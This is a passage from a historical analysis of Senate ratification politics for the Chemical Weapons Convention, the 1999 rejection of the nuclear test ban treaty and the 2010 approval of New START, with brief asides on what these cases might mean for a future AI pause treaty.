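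Lott's own vote may have mattered less than his earlier decisions to negotiate and to schedule the debate. USIA's *Lott Announces His Support of CWC* (1997) reported only 11 declared Republican supporters early that day. But before Lott announced his position, the Senate struck the first killer condition by 71–29, with Lott among the 29. At least 26 of the 71 were therefore Republicans, four more than the convention needed. The bargaining had persuaded some of them. Chuck Hagel said in the Congressional Record (1997) that he would have voted against the treaty in its original form.

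The convention's terms also made it fairly easy to support. Jeff Bingaman told the Senate that most arms treaties require the United States to give up some military capability, while this one covered weapons the country had already decided to destroy. The convention would take effect on April 29 whether or not the United States joined, so rejecting it would have left the country outside a working treaty, along with Libya and North Korea.

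### What the test ban treaty forbids

Clinton was the first world leader to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, on September 24, 1996. Its members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban covers the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed, applies to explosions of any size, and has no end date. To verify compliance, the treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and on-site inspections when a member suspects a violation. A member may withdraw if it decides that its supreme national interests require withdrawal.

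The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear technology have ratified it. The United States is one of them, so it can block the treaty for everyone. By October 1999, 26 of the 44 had ratified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. Because the treaty could not start without the United States, the Senate was not under pressure from an approaching start date, as it had been with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

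The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. In 1995 Clinton had set six safeguards as conditions for joining a test ban, much as Kennedy had offered four in 1963. Clinton's safeguards included a well-funded program to maintain the weapons without testing, strong laboratories and the ability to resume tests. Under the last, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if his officials could no longer certify that a critical type of weapon was safe and reliable.

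### Two years without a hearing

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. In January 1998 Helms told him that the Foreign Relations Committee would not consider it until he had submitted the Kyoto Protocol and the changes to the ABM Treaty. Clinton could not easily do either, because he expected to lose a vote on Kyoto and was waiting for the Russian parliament to approve START II before he submitted the ABM changes. According to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, Helms's hold led many people on both sides to put off preparing for a debate they thought would never happen.

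Daryl Kimball, who wrote that article, directed a coalition that campaigned for the treaty, but he criticizes his own side at length. He writes that the White House called the treaty a top priority but never appointed anyone to coordinate the search for votes, although it had done so for NATO expansion. In the first half of 1999, Clinton's impeachment trial and then the war over Kosovo took up most of Washington's attention.

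On July 20, 1999, all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings on the test ban treaty. Two Republicans, Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and James Jeffords of Vermont, wrote separately to urge action. Helms replied by inviting Byron Dorgan, the North Dakota Democrat who led the campaign, to write to Clinton and ask for the ABM and Kyoto agreements. On September 8, Dorgan threatened to tie up the Senate's business until it debated the treaty. Lott warned him that the treaty could lose if it was brought up too soon.

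Kyl and James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who had also opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, spent August and September lobbying undecided Republicans to vote against the test ban treaty. Kyl later said that he had 34 votes against it by September 14, enough to defeat it. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) reports that Lott polled senators himself.

The treaty's supporters did not know this. They thought 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed to win over about 15 of them. On September 22 Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, met Democratic leaders, and they agreed to propose a resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Lott might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice and judged it unlikely.

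### Lott's offer and the attempts to postpone

A week later, on September 29, Lott made that offer, proposing a vote on October 7 after ten hours of debate. When the Democrats refused, Helms told the Senate he was "absolutely astonished", according to the Congressional Record, since they had been demanding a vote for so long. On October 1 the Democrats accepted a slightly better offer, under which the Senate would vote as early as October 12. Debate would last 14 hours by Kimball's account, though the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* gives 18.

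The Democrats feared that the treaty would otherwise sit in committee until the middle of 2001 or later. Biden reasoned that if it was going to fail, the public should at least know who was responsible. But to get a date for the vote, the Democrats accepted very unfavorable terms. Each party's leader could offer only one amendment to the resolution of ratification, which ruled out the kind of bargaining that had produced 28 conditions in 1997. The Senate had also set the schedule by unanimous consent, so any one senator could block a change to it.

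The White House began a serious campaign only after this. Clinton appeared with present and former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and with some of the 32 Nobel laureates in physics who backed the treaty. On October 8 the leaders of Britain, France and Germany appealed to the Senate in The New York Times. By the end of that day, John Warner of Virginia, Pete Domenici of New Mexico, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Hagel had said they would vote no. All four were Republicans who had voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

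Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, began discussing a delay as early as October 5. Lott wanted Clinton to request one and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. The Los Angeles Times reported that Republicans feared Clinton would use the delay against them in the 2000 election without that promise. On October 11 Clinton requested the delay in writing, but he refused to promise because an international emergency might require him to seek a vote. The next day 62 senators signed a letter, organized by Warner and the New York Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan, that supported waiting until the next Congress.

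Daschle then pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 unless the international situation changed unexpectedly, and Lott tentatively agreed. But Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith told Lott they would object. Smith, a New Hampshire conservative who had left the Republican Party that summer, told the Senate that a delay would let the White House claim it had saved the treaty.

The Democrats still had one way to stop the vote without unanimous consent. The Senate had turned to a farm spending bill, so on October 13 Lott had to move to return to the treaty, and a simple majority could have refused. The motion passed 55–45, with every Democrat opposed (Congressional Record, 1999). The Warner-Moynihan letter had asked for a delay the day before. Even if all 45 Democrats signed it, at least 17 Republicans did too, and all of those Republicans now voted to go ahead. If five of them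 had switched, the motion would have failed on a tie. Specter, Jeffords and the two other Republicans who supported the treaty also voted with Lott.

### How far short it fell

That evening 44 Democrats and four Republicans, including John Chafee of Rhode Island and Gordon Smith of Oregon, voted for the treaty. Robert Byrd, who had complained that afternoon that Lott had refused to let him speak before the motion, answered "present."

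With 99 senators voting, two-thirds was 66, so the treaty fell 18 votes short. But the presiding officer referred to two-thirds of the senators present, according to the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). Including Byrd on that basis raises the threshold to 67 and the shortfall to 19, the figure the Arms Control Association reported after the vote. Clinton won 7 percent of the 54 Republicans and needed about 41 percent. The treaty also failed to win a simple majority, which even the Treaty of Versailles had won in 1920.

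The National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) lists the earlier vote by name. Comparing it with the 1999 roll call shows how Republican votes changed. The table counts Bob Smith as a Republican.

| Vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | For the test ban, 1999 | Against the test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who voted yes | 4 | 23 |
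| Republicans who voted no | 0 | 24 |
| Republicans who entered the Senate later | 0 | 4 |

If the 23 Republicans in the first row had voted yes again, the test ban treaty would have passed with 71 votes. They included Lott, Lugar, Warner, Domenici, Hagel, John McCain and both senators from Maine, Olympia Snowe and Susan Collins.

### Could a country hide small tests?

Both sides accepted that very small nuclear explosions might escape detection, but they disagreed about whether a country could gain anything from them. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratory, one of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, testified on October 7 that explosions below one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) could be useful for certain weapon designs. He thought it very unlikely that monitors would ever be able to identify explosions that small as nuclear tests. Critics also pointed to Russia's Arctic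 test site, Novaya Zemlya, where the CIA could not tell whether small tests were being carried out in secret.

Clinton agreed that such tests were hard to detect but argued that the treaty would help by giving the United States more monitoring stations and the right to request an inspection. William Cohen, the defense secretary, and General Henry Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that a test small enough to escape notice would not matter militarily. The technical reason, according to Kimball's *What Went Wrong*, is that explosions below a few hundred tons reveal too little about how a two-stage thermonuclear weapon would perform. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had also concluded in 1995 that the very smallest tests would teach a country little about building a new type of weapon.

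This evidence counters the fear that Russia or China would secretly develop advanced thermonuclear weapons, but it is weaker against Robinson's argument, which concerned other designs. Richard Perle, a former Reagan official, raised the more basic objection that the United States would obey the ban while at least one rogue state would almost certainly cheat. But the same objection applied to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and many Republicans had voted for that treaty after Lott openly admitted that he doubted its verification. Senators considering an AI pause would similarly have to judge how much a country could gain from AI training too small for inspectors to notice.

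### Could the United States maintain its warheads without testing?

Schlesinger told the Armed Services Committee that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline without underground tests. The government planned to rely on stockpile stewardship, a program of inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation that cost $4.5 billion a year. Schlesinger said the program would not be fully working for another ten years, while the treaty would ban tests forever.

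Lott and Kyl cited a 1987 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. The treaty's supporters cited a 1996 study by all three weapons laboratories, in which nuclear tests had uncovered less than 1 percent of about 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. Technicians usually found defects by taking sample warheads apart. The physicist Richard Garwin testified that the government could keep rebuilding parts to their original specifications and that they would be "as good as the day they were first made".

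These figures conflict less than they seem to. Livermore counted designs, and there were far fewer than 830 of them, so a handful of discoveries could affect a large share. The 1996 study recorded only how engineers first discovered each defect, whereas Livermore also included tests they needed to fix defects. The later study does support Kimball's narrower point that tests are a poor way to look for aging parts.

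Both sides claimed the support of the three laboratory directors. On October 7 the directors told senators that the country was heading into "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the stewardship program would succeed. When Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the program and the Senate adopted the six safeguards. The next day they wrote jointly that they were confident a well-supported program could maintain the deterrent without tests. Kimball suspects that the directors stressed the difficulties partly to protect their budgets, but he offers no direct evidence.

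Safeguard F addressed the risk that the program would fail by setting out what the president should do if it did. A senator might reasonably have doubted that any president would withdraw from a popular treaty over a technical warning, but Lott had accepted a very similar promise from Clinton in 1997 and called it "ironclad". In 1999 Daschle put all six safeguards into the resolution as his one amendment, and nobody negotiated with doubtful Republicans over what else might satisfy them.

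### Hostility toward Clinton

Many of the treaty's supporters blamed its defeat on Republican hatred of Clinton, whom the Senate had acquitted in February 1999 after the House impeached him. *Impeachment Drama Act III*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued that distrust left over from the trial did as much to defeat the treaty as its technical flaws did. John Isaacs, a veteran arms control lobbyist, said at a press conference printed as the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment* that Republicans despised Clinton so much that they would harm national security to harm him.

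The impeachment votes allow a rough test of this claim. Of the ten Republicans who had voted to acquit Clinton of perjury, three (Chafee, Jeffords and Specter) supported the treaty, compared with only one of the 45 who had voted to convict. This gap fits the claim, but the senators who voted for acquittal were mostly moderates who would have been more open to arms control under any president. The other seven who had voted to acquit him of perjury opposed the treaty. Five of them, including Warner and Ted Stevens of Alaska, had voted to convict him of obstruction of justice. But Snowe and Collins had voted to acquit him of both charges, so personal hatred does not convincingly explain their votes.

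Party loyalty explains the defeat better than hatred does. Isaacs said that Lott had treated the test ban like a domestic fight over the budget or gun control, rallying his members against a Democratic president. Lott denied putting pressure on anyone. But at least 17 senators who had asked for a delay then voted with him, 55–45, to refuse one, which shows how much control he had over procedure. In 1997 he had let Republicans vote as they chose on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they had divided 29–26.

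### Sincere doubts

Robert Kagan, a conservative foreign policy writer, thought the Republicans had voted on the merits. In *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour* (Kagan 1999), he notes that they had nothing to gain politically, since the polls were against them. One poll in June 1999 found that 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, including 80 percent of Republicans. Kagan also describes how Kyl invited experts to brief senators while the White House made little effort to win them over.

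The polls are weaker evidence than Kagan suggests. John Steinbruner, a supporter of the treaty, admitted at the press conference with Isaacs that Americans had "gone to sleep" on nuclear weapons, so a senator could probably ignore their opinion with little political risk. Kyl had his 34 votes three weeks before the first hearing, which suggests that many senators had not studied the treaty closely. Lugar, who gave detailed reasons for voting no, said that many of his colleagues knew little about the treaty and that even members of the national security committees had paid it little attention.

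Still, Lugar had long supported arms control and had no obvious reason to invent objections. Former Republican officials with similar views, such as Brent Scowcroft, also had reservations. After the vote, Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter proposed ways to fix the treaty. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), a government bulletin, reported that Republicans who had voted no generally still wanted the United States to refrain from testing and thought the Senate could approve a test ban later. This suggests that they objected to a permanent ban at zero yield because, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would remove an option they wanted to keep.

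Senators who asked for delay may have had real doubts about the treaty, or they may have wanted to avoid blame for killing a popular one. McCain said he would have preferred to wait but could not support the treaty "right now", which is consistent with either explanation. Both may have been true of many senators.

### Tactical errors

The supporters made serious mistakes. They demanded a vote without knowing how many votes they had, dismissed the risk that Lott would agree to hold one, and then accepted an agreement that five opponents could enforce. Isaacs conceded that nobody on his side had expected to lose Warner, Domenici and Lugar. Kagan, more harshly, claims that the Democrats knew they would lose and wanted an issue for the 2000 election. Their efforts to postpone the vote make his claim unlikely, at least by October.

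It is much less certain that better tactics would have won. Isaacs thought Clinton could have found the votes with six weeks or more to rouse public opinion. Thomas Graham, a former arms control negotiator who spoke at the same event, thought approval was conceivable after several months of hearings. But 28 of the senators who voted no had either opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention or entered the Senate since. Without any of them, Clinton needed 22 of the 27 Republicans who had supported the convention and were still in office. Kyl needed only six of those 27 to reach the 34 votes that would block the treaty.

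More time would probably have narrowed the margin, because senators such as Hagel had responded to negotiated conditions before, but it might not have been enough while Lott led the opposition. It is clearer that the mistakes determined how the treaty failed. In 1996 Christopher saw that he would lose and persuaded Lott to cancel the vote, and seven months later the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1999 the test ban treaty's supporters learned that they lacked the votes only after they had given up the power to stop the vote.

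The Senate's rules and sincere doubts about the test ban treaty had already given opponents a strong position, and Lott's leadership turned their opposition into a nearly party-line vote. It is hard to say how much of the contrast with 1997 comes from party, because almost everything else differed too. A Republican president had signed the chemical treaty, it required the armed forces to give up little, and the Senate voted on it under a deadline after months of bargaining.

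### The treaty since 1999

Clinton said the United States would still refrain from testing. Lott and Helms claimed that the Senate's vote had released the country from any obligation as a signatory, but by long practice the president makes that decision. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but kept the moratorium on testing. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek the Senate's consent, though he never asked for a vote. The treaty is still with the Foreign Relations Committee.

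By 2025, 178 countries had ratified the test ban treaty, but it was still not in force. Of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed, and the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Vladimir Putin said he was matching the American position, and his government said it would not test unless the United States did.

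On October 30, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Chris Wright, his energy secretary, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On November 5 Putin told officials to draft proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. Because the United States never ratified the test ban treaty, Trump would not have to withdraw from it to resume explosive testing. Under the international law of treaties, he would only have to make clear that the United States no longer intends to join.

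## New START, 2010: how 71 votes were won

On December 22, 2010, the Senate consented to New START, Barack Obama's nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71–26. Thirteen Republicans voted for it, compared with four for the test ban treaty, which the Senate had rejected eleven years earlier under another Democratic president. Jon Kyl led the Republican critics both times.

### A modest treaty with powerful backers

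Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The two countries had seven years to make the cuts. The treaty would last ten years, and they could agree to extend it by up to five. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), each could carry out 18 on-site inspections a year. They would also exchange data and give every missile and bomber its own identifier.

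New START's warhead limit was about 30 percent below the 2,200 allowed by the Moscow Treaty, which George W. Bush had signed in 2002. The real cuts were smaller, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Brookings' *New START Moves Forward* estimated that each side would keep 1,800 to 1,900 warheads. At the time of the vote, the United States had about 1,950 deployed and Russia about 2,540, according to Federation of American Scientists figures in The Washington Times. If these estimates are comparable, the United States would give up at most 150 warheads and Russia at least 640. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range (tactical) nuclear weapons, of which Russia had far more. Its only restriction on missile defense was a ban on converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors, or the reverse.

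Few people expected a fight over the treaty. Brookings, a Washington research institute, wrote after the vote that in April the treaty had looked like a "no brainer". The military leadership, American allies and nearly every former Republican secretary of state, secretary of defense and national security adviser supported it. The Senate had approved two earlier arms treaties, START I by 93–6 and the Moscow Treaty by 95–0.

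In 2010 supporters could also argue that rejecting the treaty would leave the United States with no inspections of Russian nuclear sites. Clinton had lacked that argument in 1999, when a senator who doubted the verification of the test ban could vote no without giving up any inspections. The Moscow Treaty contained no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I, which would expire in December 2009. When senators asked about the gap in 2002, Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, told them there was "plenty of time" to deal with it. The Bush administration and Russia discussed a replacement from 2006 to 2008 without agreeing on one. START I expired before Obama's negotiators had finished, and American inspectors lost access to Russian sites. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told the Foreign Relations Committee that without the treaty Russia would be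 unconstrained and "we have no insight into what they're doing".

### From Prague to the committee vote

Obama sent the treaty to the Senate on May 13. Over the summer, committees held more than 20 hearings and briefings, and the administration answered almost 1,000 written questions. The test ban treaty had waited two years for its first hearing and then gone to a vote within days.

John Kerry, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, circulated a draft resolution of ratification on September 3. Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, wrote a substitute that included suggestions from witnesses and other senators, and Kerry agreed to use it. This gave doubtful Republicans a text written by one of their own. Two days before the committee met, Bob Corker of Tennessee announced that he would cosponsor the substitute.

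James Risch, an Idaho Republican, tried to stop the September 16 meeting because of new intelligence, which he later said concerned Russian cheating. Kerry replied that the intelligence agencies had told him it did not change their judgment of the treaty. The committee then considered nine amendments, according to Collina's *Senate Committee Approves New START*. It voted 13–6 against the only one that would have changed the treaty itself, a proposal by John Barrasso of Wyoming to strike references to missile defense from the preamble.

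The hardest amendment for Democrats came from Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican. He wanted the resolution to endorse a layered missile defense and reject mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring attack by threatening to retaliate. Democrats did not want to be seen voting for mutual destruction, and one of them, Jim Webb of Virginia, spoke for the amendment. During a break, Kerry and DeMint agreed on softer wording. The committee accepted it, but DeMint did not come back for the final vote.

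The committee approved the resolution 14–4, with Lugar, Corker and Johnny Isakson of Georgia joining all 11 Democrats. But Corker said he would vote no on the Senate floor unless he first saw the administration's revised budget for the nuclear weapons complex, the laboratories and plants that maintain American warheads. The budget plan included a major new facility in his state.

### Kyl's demands and the November elections

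By August, according to Brookings, the administration had answered most questions about the treaty's terms, and the argument had moved to the weapons budget. Kyl, now the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, had made clear early on that his vote would depend on it. In May the administration had promised an extra $10 billion over ten years. In September Congress included a 10 percent increase for nuclear weapons work in a stopgap spending bill. In November the White House added another $5 billion, bringing the total weapons budget to about $85 billion over the decade, and sent officials to Arizona to brief Kyl.

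Republicans won control of the House and gained six Senate seats in the November 2 elections. On November 16, Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty before the new Congress met, because of "complex and unresolved issues" over the treaty and modernization. A Senate staff member quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* concluded that the administration would now have to offer more to get the treaty approved. The administration did not know whether Kyl was bargaining or trying to block it.

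Obama had a day or so to decide whether to wait for the new Congress. If he waited, the Foreign Relations Committee would have to approve New START again, and its new members could ask for new hearings. Officials expected a delay of six to 12 months or more. Obama decided to seek a vote without Kyl's support in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Kerry later said the president had been prepared to lose the treaty.

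This was a gamble, but waiting would have left Obama needing more Republican votes. Fifty-six Democrats and two independents who caucused with them were expected to vote yes, so he needed nine Republicans if every senator voted. In January the 58 would fall to 53, and he would need 14. Delay had helped the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1996, but in 2010 the election had already made the next Senate less favorable.

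The timing of the vote may have mattered. Three of the Republicans who voted for New START, Robert Bennett, Judd Gregg and George Voinovich, left the Senate in January 2011. If the other ten and all 53 members of the Democratic caucus had voted yes that year, the treaty would have had 63 votes, four short of two-thirds with every senator present. More bargaining might have won those four, but Kyl still opposed the treaty after receiving most of what he had asked for.

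### The December debate

On November 18 Obama appeared before reporters with James Baker, Henry Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, all prominent officials from past Republican administrations. Scowcroft had reservations about the test ban in 1999. The Senate then spent two weeks on taxes and other matters. When it turned to the treaty in mid-December, few Republicans besides Lugar had declared their support.

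Opponents tried to use up the remaining time. Kyl complained that the schedule would force senators and their staff to work through Christmas, and DeMint threatened to have the whole treaty read aloud, which he said would take one and a half to two days. Republican leaders did not ask for the reading. On December 15 the Senate voted 66–32 to begin the debate. The motion needed only a simple majority, but the result encouraged the treaty's supporters because 66 of 98 votes was just enough to meet the two-thirds requirement for consent.

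| Date in 2010 | Vote | Count | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16 | Committee approval | 14–4 | 3 |
| December 15 | Motion to begin debate | 66–32 | 9 |
| December 21 | Cloture | 67–28 | 11 |
| December 22 | Consent to ratification | 71–26 | 13 |

Republicans next tried to amend the treaty itself, which would have required Russia's agreement. John McCain wanted to remove a paragraph of the preamble that recognized a relationship between offensive weapons and missile defenses. He and other critics feared that Russia would use it to press the United States to limit its defenses. The Senate rejected his amendment 37–59 on December 18, and three more Republican amendments failed two days later. Each needed only a simple majority, but the Democrats and their allies held 58 seats and could defeat them without Republican help.

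Solash reports in *U.S. Senate Ratifies 'New Start' Nuclear Treaty With Russia* that Kyl asked whether the Senate was "just to be a rubber stamp". He had a point about the treaty's text, which negotiators had settled before most senators saw it. But senators could still amend the resolution of ratification, and supporters accepted several Republican changes.

McConnell, the Republican leader, and Kyl announced their opposition only on the weekend before the final vote. By then, according to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote*, the administration was counting on six Republicans: Lugar, Voinovich, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, and Scott Brown of Massachusetts. With the 58 votes on the Democratic side, they brought the expected total to 64.

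On the morning of December 21 Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate Republican conference, said he would vote yes. Corker, Isakson and Bennett soon said the same. The Senate voted 67–28 for cloture that day. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senate vote on Cloture (ending debate) on New START* (2010) lists Mike Johanns of Nebraska as voting no and Gregg as absent. Both voted for the treaty the next day.

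### Seven Republicans needed, thirteen won

Three Republicans, Kit Bond, Sam Brownback and Jim Bunning, missed the final vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010). Two-thirds of the 97 senators voting was 65. All 58 members of the Democratic side voted yes, so the treaty needed seven Republicans:

⌈2 × 97 / 3⌉ − 58 = 65 − 58 = 7

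The 13 who voted for it were:

- Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker of Tennessee
- Robert Bennett of Utah
- Scott Brown of Massachusetts
- Thad Cochran of Mississippi
- Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine
- Judd Gregg of New Hampshire
- Johnny Isakson of Georgia
- Mike Johanns of Nebraska
- Richard Lugar of Indiana
- Lisa Murkowski of Alaska
- George Voinovich of Ohio

The treaty passed with six votes to spare. If the three absent Republicans had voted no, it would still have had four more votes than it needed. The 13 Republicans who voted for it made up 31 percent of the party's 42 senators, compared with the 7 percent who had supported the test ban and the 53 percent who had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention.

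Seven of the 13 had been senators in 1999, and all seven had voted against the test ban: Bennett, Cochran, Collins, Gregg, Lugar, Snowe and Voinovich. They evidently did not oppose every arms treaty from a Democratic president, which supports the view that some Republicans had real objections to the test ban.

### What Obama gave for the votes

The administration's main side payment was money for the weapons complex. Figures from Brookings and the Arms Control Association show that $85 billion was the total budget for ten years, not additional funding as Solash describes it. The additions promised in May and November came to about $15 billion.

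The Senate then wrote the bargain into the resolution. One condition commits the United States to funding the ten-year plan. If Congress provides less, the president must explain within 60 days how he will make up the shortfall and whether the country should stay in the treaty. The committee had recommended ten conditions, and the final text has 14. The four additions correspond to Republican-backed amendments, accepted by voice vote after cloture, that required the president to certify his intentions or policy before the treaty took effect.

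| Subject of the added condition | Republican sponsors | Their votes on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up work on two new weapons plants and request full funding for them | Kyl | No |
| Modernize or replace long-range missiles, submarines and bombers | Kyl | No |
| Continue to improve missile defenses, and tell Russia so | McCain, Corker | McCain no, Corker yes |
| Seek talks with Russia on tactical weapons within a year | George LeMieux | No |

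Most of the sponsors voted against the treaty anyway. The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support* credits the amendments on missile defense and modernization with securing the final Republican votes. But 67 senators, two more than the treaty would need in the final vote, had already voted for cloture when the Senate accepted the amendments. Senators may have known the amendments were coming, and the amendments may have helped win over Johanns, who changed his vote overnight.

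Obama's earlier promises probably mattered more. Corker had openly made his vote depend on the weapons budget. On December 20 Obama wrote to Alexander and Cochran that he would pursue the modernization program for as long as he was president, and Alexander announced his support the next morning. One of the two plants named in the resolution, a uranium processing plant, was in Tennessee, the home state of Alexander and Corker. The money did not win over Kyl, for whom the administration had first offered it, or Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who in September had called the budget increase "a good confidence-building step". The promises seem to have reassured Republicans who were willing to support the treaty but did not want to look careless about the arsenal.

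Obama could reassure senators on missile defense without changing his plans. He wrote to McConnell on December 18 that New START did not limit American missile defenses and that he would go ahead with a system in Europe. The resolution also states that the preamble, including the words McCain had tried to delete, has no legal force.

Endorsements also made it easier for Republicans to support the treaty. Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote on December 20 that the uniformed military fully supported it. Robert Gates, the defense secretary first appointed by Bush, called for a vote that week. All the surviving Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty, according to The Washington Times, although Condoleezza Rice would have preferred to debate it in the next Congress. In 1999, both sides could quote the laboratory directors, but in 2010 opponents had no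 military or scientific authority of similar weight on their side.

The Republican leadership also fought less hard than it had in 1999. Kyl said in his last speech against New START that he had not pressed his colleagues to vote no this time. That is his own account, but it fits with how late he announced his position.

### Did bipartisan consent survive?

In his statement on the vote, Daryl Kimball (2010), who had campaigned for the test ban, called the result "remarkable in this time of hyper-partisanship" and credited Obama, Biden, Kerry and Lugar with patiently dealing with Republican concerns. Kerry had told reporters on the eve of the vote that "70 votes is yesterday's 95". He meant that a treaty could no longer expect near-unanimous support, even if its terms deserved it.

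The 71 votes can also be read less favorably. The Washington Times called New START modest and noted that no ratified treaty of its kind had received fewer yes votes. Obama had spent eight months and promised billions of dollars to win consent for small cuts that the military wanted. Brookings found it hard to avoid concluding that some Republican leaders had treated the process as a political fight with the White House.

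The Senate's vote on the Moscow Treaty supports that conclusion. Sixteen of the 26 senators who voted against New START were in the Senate when it approved the Moscow Treaty 95–0 in March 2003. Only five senators missed that vote, so at least 11 of the 16 had supported a Republican president's treaty with no inspections of its own. Some of them now objected that a Democratic president's treaty allowed too few inspections. In 2003, Bush had already decided to make the Moscow Treaty's cuts, and START I's inspections still had more than six years to run. But these differences hardly explain why a treaty that restored inspections lost so many of the same votes.

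Some opponents had objections that party alone does not explain. Michael Enzi of Wyoming, who had asked for "a good treaty" on climate in 1997, wanted a guarantee that the Air Force would keep 450 missile silos. Some of the Air Force's long-range missiles were based in Wyoming, and the state's other senator, Barrasso, had already tried to protect them in committee. Enzi also worried about Russia's advantage in tactical weapons, which he put at ten to one.

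Enzi's complaint about haste is weaker. He said the full Senate had been given more than a year to consider earlier treaties of this importance. That was true of START I, but the Senate approved the 1963 test ban seven weeks after its signature and the ABM Treaty ten weeks after, compared with more than eight months for New START. He had a stronger case when he said that senators outside the Foreign Relations Committee had less chance to question officials, and that the administration had not given every senator the full negotiating record.

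Both verdicts are partly right. Enough Republicans were still willing to support a Democratic president's treaty, but almost every senior Republican outside the Senate supported this one, and it required the armed forces to give up little. The 13 Republicans who voted for it might not have accepted deeper cuts. Paula DeSutter, who had been responsible for verification in the Bush administration, predicted after the vote that the rest of Obama's arms control agenda would have a much harder time in the next Senate.

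### Did the spending undo the gain?

The deal had an obvious drawback for anyone who wanted fewer nuclear weapons. Obama obtained small reductions for a limited period and in return promised to modernize or replace the missiles, submarines and bombers, which would remain in service long after the treaty's limits ended. Like Kennedy's safeguards in 1963, which kept underground testing going, the deal won support for arms control by promising more weapons work. Kimball himself wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the major nuclear powers had made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years and were all racing to improve their arsenals.

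Supporters pointed out that most of the $85 billion was not new money, so at most about $15 billion of it could be attributed to the treaty. They also noted that new weapons had to fit within the same limits as the old ones, and that New START explicitly allowed both countries to modernize. In 2010 Kimball also argued that a well-funded weapons complex should convince senators that the United States no longer needed nuclear tests, which would improve the chances of the test ban treaty.

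The test ban part of this argument did not work out, because Obama never asked for a vote. The point about limits was sound until they expired. The criticism is stronger now, because the United States is still replacing its weapons and no treaty restricts how many it deploys. But rejecting New START would probably not have stopped the modernization, which Kyl and other opponents wanted with or without a treaty.

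### Extension, suspension and expiry

Russia's parliament approved New START in January 2011, and it took effect on February 5. Both countries completed their reductions by the deadline of February 5, 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). In 2021, soon after Biden became president, the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. The Senate did not vote again, because it had already consented to the extension clause in 2010. An AI pause treaty could include a similar clause, so that a later president could renew the pause without needing 67 votes.

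The inspections that had helped win Senate support for the treaty lasted only nine years. Both countries stopped them in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them, as The Republic reported. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and Putin said Russia could not allow Americans to inspect its nuclear sites. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits, but the United States could no longer verify this through on-site inspections.

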